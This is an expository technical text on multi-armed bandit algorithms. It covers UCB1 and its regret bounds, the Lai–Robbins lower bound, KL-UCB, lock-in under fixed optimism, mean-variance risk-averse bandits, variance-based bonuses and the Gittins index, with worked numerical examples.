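The greedy learner, choosing between a safe arm that always gives 0.5 and a risky arm that succeeds six times in ten, dropped the better arm with probability 2/3. A learner using the UCB1 bonus can add it to the risky arm only, since it already knows what the safe arm gives. If the risky arm failed every time, this learner would switch to the safe arm after 27 failures. Three rounds later, the risky arm's index would pass 0.5 again and the learner would retry it.

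### Why the regret grows only logarithmically

Returning to neglected arms costs something when those arms really are bad. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the best arm's mean and that of some inferior arm. When UCB1 picks the inferior arm, at least one of three things must be true:

- the best arm has had such bad luck that its index is below its true mean;
- the inferior arm has had such good luck that its average exceeds its true mean by at least its whole bonus;
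- the inferior arm's bonus is still more than half of $\Delta$.

If none of them held, the inferior arm's index would be below the best arm's true mean, $\mu_a+\Delta$, and the best arm's index would be above it.

The first two are the errors already counted, and together they account for about 3.3 rounds on average, however long the game lasts. The third ends once the learner has played the inferior arm often enough. Half of $\Delta$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$ as soon as $n$ is greater than $8\ln T/\Delta^2$. Hence, as Auer and colleagues proved,

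$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]\;\le\;\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^2}+1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\,.$$

Each of these plays adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so this arm contributes at most about $8\ln T/\Delta$. The result holds after any number of rounds, while earlier results of this kind held only in the limit as $T$ goes to infinity.

With means of 0.6 and 0.5, the bound allows about 7,370 plays of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds and about 11,060 in a million, or 74% and 1.1% of the rounds. In a game of fewer than about 7,100 rounds, the bound exceeds the number of rounds and guarantees nothing. A second type of bound is more informative when the arms' means are very close. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a version of the rule with normally distributed noise, regret over $T$ rounds with $K$ arms grows no faster than about $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$, whatever the differences between the means.

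UCB1 has a logarithmic guarantee, but other rules can do better in practice. Auer and colleagues also analysed an ε-greedy rule in which ε falls in proportion to $1/t$. In their simulations of 100,000 plays, this rule nearly always did best when they tuned it to the problem, but its performance worsened quickly when it was poorly tuned. Their guarantee for this rule also requires the learner to know in advance a lower limit on the difference between the best arm and the next.

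### The Lai–Robbins bound and tighter indices

The Lai–Robbins lower bound, which rules out anything slower than logarithmic growth, applies to policies that are consistent, meaning that on every problem in some family their regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$. This condition excludes a learner who always plays arm A, and so has no regret if A happens to be best and enormous regret if it isn't. For a consistent policy, and any inferior arm $a$,

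$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\ln T}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu^*)}\,,$$

where $\nu_a$ and $\nu^*$ are the reward distributions of arm $a$ and the best arm. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly samples from the first distribution reveal that they did not come from the second. For rewards of 0 or 1 with means $p$ and $q$ it is

$$d(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,.$$

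To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5. A learner that rarely tries B can't distinguish this case from one in which B succeeds slightly more than 60% of the time, and it would do badly in that second case. Each play of B gives about $d(0.5, 0.6)\approx 0.0204$ units of evidence against the second case. A mistake there could mean choosing the worse arm for nearly $T$ rounds, so the learner must keep the probability of this mistake to about $1/T$, which takes $\ln T$ units of evidence. It therefore needs about $\ln T/0.0204$, or $49\ln T$, plays of B.

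The guarantee for UCB1 allows $800\ln T$, about sixteen times as many. Part of the difference comes from loose steps in the proof, and part from the bonus, which depends only on the number of plays and the round. With means of 0.9 and 0.8, the Lai–Robbins figure is about $23\ln T$, less than half the figure for 0.6 and 0.5. The means still differ by 0.1, but rewards vary less when the means are close to 1, so the learner needs fewer plays to detect the difference.

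Lai and Robbins found policies that reach their own bound, and these too were index policies, as *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) points out. Their index is hard to compute, however, because it uses the whole sequence of an arm's rewards. KL-UCB is a simpler rule, which Garivier and Cappé (2011) analysed in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*. Its index is the highest mean that the arm's record hasn't yet made too implausible, in one version the largest $q$ for which

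$$n_a\, d(\hat\mu_a,q)\;\le\;\ln t+3\ln\ln t .$$

For the two arms at $t=25$, this gives about 0.91 for A and 0.98 for B. The learner again picks B, but now neither index exceeds 1. Replacing $d(p,q)$ with $2(p-q)^2$ and the right-hand side with $4\ln t$ gives exactly UCB1. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) notes that UCB is, in this sense, a special case of KL-UCB. Garivier and Cappé proved a better regret bound for KL-UCB than for UCB whenever rewards are bounded, and showed that KL-UCB reaches the Lai–Robbins bound when rewards are 0 or 1. KL-UCB was also the only method in their simulations that always beat basic UCB.

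Bayes-UCB, the percentile rule described earlier, gets its bonus from the learner's beliefs. The learner's distribution for an arm with few plays is wide, so the percentile lies well above the distribution's centre. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Bayes-UCB also matches the Lai–Robbins bound when rewards are 0 or 1 and the prior is uniform. Other indices account for how much an arm's measured rewards vary.

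### When the bonus stops growing

The UCB1 bonus is the product of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks as the learner plays the arm, and $\sqrt{2\ln t}$, which grows with time. If a learner replaces the second factor with a constant, the bonus becomes $\sqrt{\eta/n}$. This learner still explores, and it prefers the arm it has tried less when two arms have the same average.

It can also get stuck on the safe arm. In the example with the safe and risky arms, a risky arm that has failed in all of its first $n$ plays has an index of $\sqrt{\eta/n}$, which is below 0.5 once $n$ exceeds $4\eta$. With $\eta=1$, this happens after five straight failures, which have probability $0.4^5$, or 1%. The learner then stops playing the risky arm, so its index never changes again. Other bad runs bring the total chance of lock-in to about 2%. That is far below the greedy learner's 67%, but a learner who locks in loses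 0.1 in every later round, so expected regret still grows in proportion to $T$.

Banihashem and colleagues proved that this happens for every kind of behaviour in their model of customers and reviews, where an index may lie anywhere within $\sqrt{\eta/n}$ of a product's average. Before the first customer arrives, each product already has $N_0$ reviews, from journalists or paid testers, say. Each review is 0 or 1, and the better product's mean is higher by $\Delta$. They showed that

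$$P(\text{no customer ever buys the better product})\;\ge\;\Omega\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\eta}{N_0}}\right)e^{-O(\eta+N_0\Delta^2)} .$$

The $\Omega$ and $O$ notation omits constants that depend on how close the means may come to 0 or 1. If $\Delta$ is small compared with $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, the exponent reduces to $-O(\eta)$. The bound doesn't depend on the number of customers, $T$, so if $\eta$ is constant, the probability of failure stays above a fixed level as $T$ grows. The regret is at least $\Delta\,T$ times that probability.

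The proof considers the unlucky case where the better product's initial reviews average less than some level $q_1$ and the other product's average never falls below a higher level $q_2$. If $q_2-q_1$ is more than $2\sqrt{\eta/N_0}$, every customer buys the worse product, even one who judges the better product as generously and the other as harshly as the model allows. The better product then gets no new reviews to correct its score. An average of $N_0$ reviews typically misses the true mean by about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, so the better product's initial average must fall short of its true mean by a few times $\sqrt\eta$ typical errors, whatever $N_0$ is. The chance of so large an error falls exponentially with $\eta$.

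With $\eta=1$ and means between 0.25 and 0.75, the theorem requires more than a thousand initial reviews for each product. For smaller numbers, Banihashem and colleagues proved that all but a fixed number of customers buy the worse product, again with probability at least $e^{-O(\eta)}$. This slightly weaker result requires two mild conditions on how customers respond to reviews.

"Unbiased" customers, who go by the plain average, are greedy learners with $\eta=0$. For small $\Delta$, their probability of failure is at least of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, so quadrupling the number of initial reviews only halves this bound. By comparison, if the better product has a mean of one half, the probability that its first 100 reviews are all zeros is only about $10^{-30}$. Once $N_0$ is well above $1/\Delta^2$, however, the initial reviews usually show which product is better, and the lower bound on the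 probability of failure becomes very small.

Pessimists subtract the allowance instead of adding it. If there are enough initial reviews for their level of pessimism, they too fail with probability at least of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$ when $\Delta$ is small. This bound is the same whether their pessimism is mild, severe, or varies between customers. Pessimism makes customers avoid the product they know least about, so nobody corrects its score.

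Unbiased customers can fail even if they start out with correct beliefs about the products in general. Suppose the two products' means come from a known prior under which the first is better by 0.1 on average. Banihashem and colleagues proved that there is at least a 10% chance that nobody ever buys the second. Let $Z$ be the expected advantage of the first product given the reviews so far. New reviews leave $Z$ unchanged on average, so its expected value is still 0.1 when somebody first buys the second product, or at the end if nobody does. $Z$ must be zero or less if somebody is about to buy the second product, and it can't exceed 1 if nobody ever does, so the probability that nobody does must be at least 0.1. The result holds even when reviews of one product carry information about the other.

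### How optimistic is optimistic enough?

When every customer adds the full allowance $\sqrt{\eta/n}$, Banihashem and colleagues found an upper limit on regret that nearly matches the lower one. Leaving out constants and a factor that depends on $\Delta$, it is

$$T\,e^{-\Omega(\eta)}+\frac{\eta}{\Delta}\,.$$

The first term is the loss from getting stuck, and the second is the loss from exploring. If $\eta$ is constant, the first term grows in proportion to $T$. If $\eta$ is a large enough multiple of $\ln T$, the first term stops growing and the second is logarithmic, as with UCB1.

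A smaller bonus would not be enough for the risky arm. The chance that this arm fails on every try until the learner gives up on it is about $0.4^{4\eta+1}$, and the learner then loses 0.1 in each of nearly $T$ rounds. To keep the expected loss from growing with $T$, $0.4^{4\eta}$ must shrink at least as fast as $1/T$, so $\eta$ must be at least about $0.27\ln T$. The learner loses more from an early mistake in a longer game, so it must make that mistake correspondingly less likely.

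So an exploration bonus does not guarantee that a learner will find the best arm. A person who adds a fixed amount of optimism to whatever is unfamiliar may still settle on the wrong option for life. In simulations with 1,000 customers and arm means of 0.55 and 0.45, or 0.51 and 0.49, Banihashem and colleagues found significant failures at several levels of $\eta$. Failures were rarer when customers were more optimistic, and the simulations then had to run to 10,000 customers to make them apparent.

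Only a few customers need to be optimists, though. If each customer is an optimist with probability $q$, and the others behave in any way the model allows, the bound on regret keeps the same form, with the exploration term divided by $q$. The optimists buy the better product often enough to make its score accurate. This narrows the range of opinions consistent with its reviews until even the pessimists prefer it. With one optimist in a hundred, exploration may take a hundred times as long, but the whole population's regret is still logarithmic if those few are optimistic enough for $\eta$ to grow with $\ln T$.

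The bonus must grow with $\ln T$, but the multiple also matters. Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011), in *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies*, studied the bonus $\sqrt{\rho\ln t/n}$, which is UCB1's when $\rho=2$. Regret is logarithmic for any $\rho$ above one half. They proved that when $\rho$ is below one half, regret on some problems grows roughly like $T^{1-2\rho}$, which is $\sqrt T$ for $\rho=0.25$ and $T^{0.8}$ for $\rho=0.1$. But if each arm always gives the same reward, regret is about $\rho\ln T/\Delta$ for each inferior arm, so a small $\rho$ is an advantage. They also showed that no policy can match the better choice of $\rho$ on both kinds of problem by working out which kind it faces.

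The logarithm can also stay constant during play. Chen and colleagues use the bonus $\sqrt{2\ln(T^2/\delta)/n}$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds, known in advance, and $\delta$ is a small tolerance for error. An arm's index then changes only when the arm is tried, as the strict definition requires, and regret is still logarithmic. This learner can lock in to an inferior arm, but the bonus is large enough from the first round to make that very unlikely within $T$ rounds. If the game continued far beyond $T$ with the same bonus, the learner would be like Banihashem and colleagues' optimists.

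Too large a bonus can also increase regret. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) examines learners who face a sequence of decisions in each episode, and finds that the usual logarithmic bonus is larger than needed to limit regret on the hardest problems, where the excess unavoidably adds a logarithmic factor. The paper cites a similar result for UCB in bandits. But *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses much larger bonuses, which grow as a power of the number of episodes, to limit the chance of a disastrous run. These bonuses raise average regret, so the right size depends on whether average regret or the worst runs matter more.

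## Weighting options by variance

UCB1 gives equal bonuses to two arms that the learner has played equally often, even if one always gives the same reward and the other's rewards vary between 0 and 1. Other indices take this variation into account. Some add or subtract a multiple of the arm's reward variance (the average squared distance of its rewards from their mean), because the learner likes or dislikes erratic rewards for their own sake. Others add a multiple of the learner's uncertainty about the arm's mean, to encourage the learner to find out more. Either rule could be called "variance-weighted", but only the uncertainty shrinks as the learner plays the arm.

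### The same two arms under both rules

Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, while arm B pays 1 with probability 0.48 and 0 otherwise. B's reward variance is 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.25, and A's is zero. A learner that adds 0.1 times the reward variance to each arm's mean reward gives B an index of 0.505 and prefers it to A. A learner that subtracts the same amount gives B an index of 0.455 and prefers A. More experience doesn't change either preference, because B's reward variance stays the same.

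The uncertainty about B's mean, by contrast, shrinks as B is played more. The average of $n$ independent rewards has a variance equal to the reward variance divided by $n$. For B, this is about 0.0025 after 100 plays. Adding a tenth of that to B's average gives an index of 0.48025, so the learner chooses A. Many rules use the square root of this variance, the standard error, because it is in the same units as the rewards. The table shows B's index under each rule, assuming that B's measured average and variance equal the true ones.

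| Plays of B | Average + 0.1 × reward variance | Average + 0.1 × variance of the estimated mean | Average + 0.1 × standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.530 |
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.486 | 0.505 |
| 25 | 0.505 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.480 | 0.485 |

After one play, the two variances are equal, so an observer who sees a learner choose B early can't tell whether it likes risk or is curious. If it still chooses B over A after a hundred plays, curiosity of this size can't explain the choice.

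### Mean-variance rules

A doctor may prefer a treatment that helps every patient moderately to one that works better on average but badly harms a few. Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, brought this preference into bandit problems, using a measure that Harry Markowitz had proposed for investment portfolios. They score each arm by

$$\mathrm{MV}_a=\sigma_a^2-\rho\,\mu_a ,$$

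where $\sigma_a^2$ is the arm's reward variance, and the best arm is the one with the lowest score. The constant $\rho$ is the learner's tolerance for risk. At $\rho=0$ the learner cares only about steadiness, and as $\rho$ grows the problem approaches the ordinary one of finding the highest mean.

Only the order of the arms matters, so we can divide by $\rho$ and reverse the sign to get $\mu_a-\sigma_a^2/\rho$. Subtracting a tenth of the variance is therefore the same as setting $\rho=10$. The meaning of $\rho$ varies between papers. *Multiarmed Bandits Problem Under the Mean-Variance Setting* (2022) minimises $(1-\rho)\sigma^2-\rho\mu$, so the same preference corresponds to $\rho\approx0.91$. *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2014) allows the score to be a general function of the mean and variance.

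A risk-averse learner still has to explore, because it knows neither the means nor the variances. Sani and colleagues' rule, MV-LCB, chooses the arm with the lowest value of

$$\hat\sigma_a^2-\rho\hat\mu_a-(5+\rho)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_a}}\,,$$

where the hats mark measured values, $n_a$ is the number of plays and $\delta$ sets the confidence level. Low scores are good here, so subtracting the last term makes a little-known arm more attractive. The 5 allows for error in the measured variance and the $\rho$ for error in the average. If $\delta$ is fixed in advance, the index depends only on the arm's own history and meets the strict definition. Sani and colleagues also describe a version for games of unknown length, in which a quantity that rises with the round number replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$, so that version meets only the looser definition.

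The exploration term is much larger than the risk term for a long time. With $\rho=10$, 1,000 rounds, and $\delta$ set to one in a million as the paper's theorem suggests, B's risk penalty is 0.025 in units of reward, but its exploration bonus after 100 plays is 0.39. If the measured values stayed at the true ones, the learner would play B in about 380 rounds, although B has both the lower mean and the higher variance.

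Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Bandits*, describe a similar index in which the learner picks the highest value of

$$\rho\,\hat\mu_a-(1-\rho)\,\hat\sigma_a+c\sqrt{\frac{\beta\ln t}{2n_a}}\,.$$

This index penalises the standard deviation, $\hat\sigma_a$, instead of the variance, and includes the round number $t$. With enough plays, the last term becomes small, while the penalty approaches a constant.

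Variance is a crude measure of risk. It penalizes unusually high rewards as much as unusually low ones, and it can make a learner reject an arm that never pays less than the one it chooses. With $\rho=0.5$, an arm that pays 1 a fifth of the time and otherwise 0 has a score of 0.16 − 0.1 = 0.06. An arm that always pays 0 has a score of 0, and the learner prefers it because lower scores are better. Sani and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest replacing variance with conditional value at risk, which averages the worst outcomes.

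A learner can avoid risky arms even if its index contains no variance penalty. Greedy sampling alone can cause this, as the hot stove effect shows, and so can a distorted view of the rewards. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a learner whose only objective is to maximise its return, but which gives losses extra weight and overrates small probabilities. When the riskier arm was better, it earned an average of 82 over 300 rounds, compared with 100 for an unbiased UCB learner. When the safer arm was better, it earned 161, compared with 156 for the unbiased learner.

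### Why the best arm may not be the best plan

In an ordinary bandit problem, a player who knew all the means would play the best arm throughout. With mean-variance scores, playing one arm throughout can be wrong, because Sani and colleagues measure the variance of the learner's whole sequence of rewards. Switching between arms with different means adds to that variance. For example, if one arm always gives a reward of 0 and another always gives 1, each has zero variance, but a learner who alternates between them gets rewards with a variance of 0.25.

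*Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* (Vakili and Zhao, 2016) gives a two-round example in which switching arms helps. Both arms have normally distributed rewards. Arm 1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and arm 2 has mean 1 and variance 2.1. With $\rho=1$, their scores are 1 and 1.1, so arm 1 is better because it has the lower score. The player wants to minimise the sum of the two rewards' squared distances from their average, minus the total reward. Playing arm 1 twice gives an expected result of 1.

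Now suppose the first play of arm 1 pays $x$. For two rewards, the sum of squared distances is half the square of their difference. Playing arm 1 again therefore gives an expected result of

$$\tfrac12(x^2+1)-x ,$$

while switching to arm 2 gives

$$\tfrac12\big((x-1)^2+2.1\big)-x-1 .$$

The second expression minus the first is $0.05-x$, so the player should switch whenever the first reward is above 0.05. After a high first reward, arm 2's higher mean is closer to what the player has already earned. Vakili and Zhao cautiously used a threshold of 0.5, which still brings the expected result below 0.7.

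In longer games, the value of a play depends on the average of everything earned so far, including rewards from other arms. An index computed only from an arm's own history can't reflect this. But if one arm has a strictly better score than the others, the ideal plan beats always playing that arm by less than a fixed amount, however long the game lasts.

Near-ties cause more trouble. If two arms have the same score but different means, MV-LCB keeps switching between them to find out which is better, and the switching creates variance. In the example of the arms paying 0 and 1, with $\rho=0$, the learner loses 0.25 per round for as long as the game lasts. To avoid this, Sani and colleagues proposed trying every arm equally for a set period and then playing the apparent best until the end. This too can be written as a strict index policy, in which each arm has a very high index until it has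 had its share of trials, and then an index fixed at its score in those trials.

Vakili and Zhao proved that no policy can make its worst-case total regret grow more slowly than $T^{2/3}$, and the try-then-commit rule achieves that rate. The corresponding rate for ordinary bandits is $\sqrt T$, so worst-case problems are harder for a risk-averse learner. Vakili and Zhao also showed that regret can still be logarithmic on a fixed problem with a unique best arm if the learner uses MV-UCB, a version of the index rule whose bonus contains $\ln t$.

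### Using measured variance to set the bonus

A risk-neutral learner also has a reason to measure variance. Estimating an arm's mean takes many more plays when its rewards vary widely than when they are steady, so a bonus meant to cover the likely error should be larger for an arm with higher variance.

Auer and colleagues tried this in UCB1-Tuned, a variant of UCB1. For rewards between 0 and 1, its bonus is

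$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}\,\min\Big\{\frac14,\;\hat\sigma_a^2+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}\Big\}}\,.$$

The term after $\hat\sigma_a^2$ allows for the true variance being higher than the measured one. The value 1/4 is the highest variance such rewards can have. The rule did well in simulations but was presented without a proof.

Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, supplied a proof for a related rule, UCB-V. They first showed that if $n$ independent rewards lie between 0 and $b$ and have measured variance $V$, then with probability at least $1-3e^{-x}$,

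$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2Vx}{n}}+\frac{3bx}{n}\,.$$

When $b=1$ and $V$ is at its maximum of 1/4, the first term is $\sqrt{x/(2n)}$, which equals the allowance in the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. A lower variance shrinks this term. The second term accounts for the error in estimating the variance, and it falls faster, in proportion to $1/n$. UCB-V uses the right-hand side as its bonus, typically with $x=1.2\ln t$.

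The next table compares the bonuses for arms A and B in a game with several other arms, where the learner has not been told that A is constant.

| Rule | A, 100 plays, round 1,000 | B, 100 plays, round 1,000 | A, 1,000 plays, round 10,000 | B, 1,000 plays, round 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 0.372 | 0.372 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| UCB1-Tuned | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.035 | 0.048 |
| UCB-V | 0.249 | 0.452 | 0.033 | 0.107 |

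UCB-V favours the higher-variance arm, as a risk-loving learner would, but this preference fades as plays accumulate. In the table, B's advantage from the bonus falls from 0.20 to 0.07, and it keeps shrinking after that.

The bonuses in UCB1-Tuned and UCB-V both contain $\ln t$, so these are index policies only if an arm's index may depend on the round number. Audibert and colleagues also studied a strict version, PAC-UCB, which replaces $\ln t$ with a function of the number of times the arm has been played. With probability at least $1-\beta$, where the user chooses $\beta$, PAC-UCB plays each inferior arm no more than a fixed number of times, however long the game lasts. Otherwise, it may settle on an inferior arm and keep losing reward at a steady rate.

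UCB-V improves on UCB1's guarantee mainly by depending less on the assumed range of the rewards, $b$. For an inferior arm whose mean is $\Delta$ below the best, UCB-V's regret bound is $10(\sigma^2/\Delta+2b)\ln T$, compared with $8b^2\ln T/\Delta$ for UCB1, leaving out terms that don't grow with $T$. Suppose $\Delta=0.1$ and $\sigma^2=0.01$, and the learner knows only that no reward exceeds 10, so $b=10$. The bounds are then $201\ln T$ for UCB-V and $8{,}000\ln T$ for UCB1. But if $b=1$, $\Delta=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, they are $25\ln T$ and $16\ln T$, so UCB1 has the better guarantee when the difference between the arms is large.

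In experiments, too, neither approach is always better. Izri, Groz and Maniu (2026), in *UCB-min*, compared UCB1 with a newer variant, UCB-V2, on simulated problems with 20 arms. When the rewards had low variance, the final regret was 95 for UCB-V2 and 1,006 for UCB1. When the variance was high, it was 2,323 for UCB-V2 and 1,064 for UCB1. Their own rule, which uses the smaller of the two bonuses for each arm, had the lowest regret of the compared rules in both cases, with 93 and 958.

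In the high-variance experiments, the rules assumed a range of 1, but the rewards had standard deviations of 2 to 4, so none of the guarantees applied. UCB1 did well with a smaller bonus than its theory requires. When Izri and colleagues gave the rules the correct range on a set of film ratings, every rule explored so much that its regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. The experiments are therefore better evidence that large bonuses increase regret over a limited number of rounds than that variance is the wrong thing to measure.

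UCB-V2 meets the strict definition because it uses the logarithm of the total number of rounds, which is known in advance, but the combined rule does not, because UCB1's bonus changes with $t$.

### Measuring variance from a few plays

After one play, an arm's measured variance is always zero. After two plays of B, it is still zero half the time, because the two rewards match. The problem is worse when one outcome is rare. If an arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, there is a 61% chance that the learner sees no failure in 50 plays and records a variance of zero.

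This is why UCB-V needs its second term. Suppose its bonus had only the first term, and the learner faced the earlier choice between a safe arm paying 0.5 and a risky arm that succeeds six times in ten. If the first play of the risky arm fails, both its average and its measured variance are zero, so its index is zero and stays there, because the growing logarithm is multiplied by the variance. At least 40% of such learners would end up playing only the safe arm. Audibert and colleagues proved that making the second term smaller than $b\ln t/(2n)$ makes regret grow as a power of $T$ on some problems.

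But the second term makes the rule slow to start. The inequality behind it is uninformative after three plays or fewer, because its error bound is then larger than the whole range of rewards. Izri and colleagues found that, over only 300 rounds on data from an educational website, UCB1 tended to do better at first and UCB-V2 later.

A rule for normally distributed rewards, which Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, starts by playing each arm three times. Its bonus is then the measured standard deviation multiplied by

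$$\sqrt{t^{\,2/(n_a-2)}-1}\,.$$

In round 1,000, this multiplier is about 1,000 for an arm with three plays, 2.2 for one with ten and 0.39 for one with a hundred. If the learner knew the true standard deviation, the usual multipliers would be 2.1, 1.2 and 0.37. Not knowing the variance greatly increases the multiplier after three plays but barely changes it after a hundred. This rule also uses the round number.

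A risk-averse learner without an exploration bonus would correct errors in its variance estimates unevenly, as it does errors in the average. If it overestimates an arm's variance, it may never play that arm enough to correct the estimate.

### Bonuses from the learner's own beliefs

A Bayesian learner can read its uncertainty directly from its beliefs. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus proportional to the standard deviation of the learner's posterior distribution, which describes its beliefs after seeing the data. They designed it for problems in which actions also change the learner's situation. In a bandit problem only the uncertainty about mean rewards matters, and the index becomes

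$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_a\mid\text{data}]+\beta\,\mathrm{SD}[\mu_a\mid\text{data}] .$$

If a learner starts out considering every success rate for B equally likely and then sees 48 successes in 100 plays, its posterior standard deviation for that rate is 0.049. After 10,000 plays with the same proportion of successes, it is 0.005, while the standard deviation of B's rewards is still about 0.5. Sorg and colleagues stress that their variance measures what the agent doesn't know, so it tends towards zero with experience, however random the world is.

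Prior knowledge can make the bonus disappear much sooner. If the learner knows that each arm's reward never changes, one play removes all uncertainty about that arm, but a bonus based only on the number of plays would keep sending the learner back to it.

If $\beta$ is constant and the learner's beliefs about the arms are independent, this is a strict index policy, and lock-in is possible, as it was for customers with a fixed amount of optimism. If the beliefs are linked, it isn't an index policy. For example, if a busker knows that a festival fills both pitches at once, a day at the Bridge changes the Market's bonus. Sorg and colleagues consider the ability to use such links a strength of their method.

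### Changing the spread but not the mean

A steerer is someone who tries to influence which arm the learner chooses. The formula for a risk-weighted index implies that a steerer could do this without changing any arm's average reward. None of the papers above tests this implication.

An arm whose reward has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ has index $\mu+w\sigma^2$, where $w$ is negative for a risk-averse learner. If the steerer either adds $d$ to the arm's reward or subtracts $d$ from it, with equal probability and independently of everything else, the mean stays the same and the variance rises by $d^2$, so the index changes by $wd^2$.

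With $w=-0.1$, arm A has an index of 0.5 and B has 0.455. Suppose the steerer wants the learner to choose B. The steerer can raise B's index to 0.48 by making it pay a constant 0.48, and lower A's to 0.475 by replacing its constant 0.5 with a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. The learner now prefers B, although A still pays 0.02 more per round on average. The learner is also worse off by its own standard, since the best index has fallen from 0.5 to 0.48.

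Rewards between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4, so the steerer can't overcome a difference in means of more than $|w|/4$, or 0.025 here. The steerer must also know the sign of $w$, because the same changes would make A more attractive to a risk-loving learner. The learner responds only to the variance it has measured, so it may have to play A several times before its estimate reflects the change.

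Learners with no risk preference respond differently to variance. Under UCB-V, higher variance increases an arm's bonus and attracts extra plays, but those plays shrink the bonus again, so the steerer gets more visits to the arm without creating a lasting preference for it. Variance isn't part of the index for UCB1 or a greedy learner, though it can make a greedy learner more likely to lock in.

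## Far-sighted agents that follow an index

A learner who always picks the option with the highest index can care about more than her next reward, even though she never compares plans. Suppose the busker hears of a new pitch, the Harbour. It pays either €20 every day or nothing at all. She thinks the two are equally likely, and one visit will tell her which is true. The Bridge pays a known €12 a day. She values each day's tips at 90% of the previous day's, so staying at the Bridge forever is worth €120. If she tries the Harbour first and it pays, she gets €200. If it doesn't, she loses a day and goes back to the Bridge, which is worth €108. The average is €154, so she should go to the Harbour, although she expects to earn only €10 there on the first day.

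She can reach the same decision by using the Harbour's index instead of comparing plans. The index is €18.18, calculated from facts about the Harbour alone, and it leads to the right choice whatever the Bridge pays.

### The Gittins index

Let $\beta$ be the discount factor, here 0.9, so that a reward $t$ rounds from now counts for $\beta^t$ times its amount. Let $x$ be the arm's current state, which for a learner means what she believes about it. The Gittins index is

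$$G(x)=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^t r_t \,\big|\, x\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^t \,\big|\, x\big]}\,.$$

Here $\tau$ is a stopping rule, a rule for when to give up the arm that can depend only on the rewards so far. The numerator is the expected discounted reward up to that point, and the denominator is the expected discounted time spent. The index is therefore the highest average reward per round the agent can get from the arm if it can choose when to quit.

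If the busker plans to leave the Harbour after one day whatever happens, the ratio is €10/1, or €10. If she plans to leave only when it pays nothing, the expected reward is half of €200, or €100. The expected time is half of one day plus half of ten discounted days, or 5.5. The ratio is therefore €100/5.5, or about €18.18, and no other rule gives a higher one.

The Gittins index theorem states that always playing the arm with the highest index maximises expected discounted reward. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, repeats an anecdote about how unlikely a solution once seemed. A well-known researcher, asked what he would say if told that the bandit problem had been solved, replied that it was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

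The index is also the sure daily payment that would leave the learner indifferent between taking it permanently and trying the arm first. If the Bridge paid €18.18 a day, both plans would be worth about €182. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, treat this as a general principle for decisions under uncertainty, where the decision-maker replaces each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one and compares the certain options.

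Calculating the index requires a computer for most arms. Weber gives index values for drugs that either work or fail, assuming that the doctor initially considers every success rate equally likely and that $\beta$ is 0.9.

| Successes and failures so far | Expected success rate | Gittins index | Premium over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.500 | 0.703 | 0.203 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.635 | 0.135 |
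| 3 and 3 | 0.500 | 0.581 | 0.081 |
| 7 and 7 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.400 | 0.5163 | 0.116 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.462 | 0.5156 | 0.054 |

Like an exploration bonus, the premium shrinks as evidence builds up. In the last two rows, the doctor should narrowly prefer the drug that has worked once in three tries to the one that has worked five times in eleven.

With a constant $\beta$, the index depends only on the arm's own history, so this far-sighted learner follows an index policy in the strict sense. She can also lock in to the wrong arm. Rothschild's patient seller was in effect following the Gittins index when she gave up on the better price.

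### The prevailing-charge proof

Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, found a proof that needs almost no algebra. In it, a gambler must pay a charge each time he plays an arm, and may stop whenever he likes. The arm's index is the highest charge at which he is still willing to start. At a charge of €18.18 a day, he loses €8.18 on average on his first day at the Harbour. He also has a half chance of making €1.82 a day for ever after that, and this chance is worth €8.18 today, so he breaks even.

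If the arm does badly and its index falls below the charge, he would rather stop. Suppose the charge then drops to the new index, so that continuing is again just worthwhile. If the arm does well, the charge stays the same. This "prevailing charge" is therefore the lowest index the arm has had so far.

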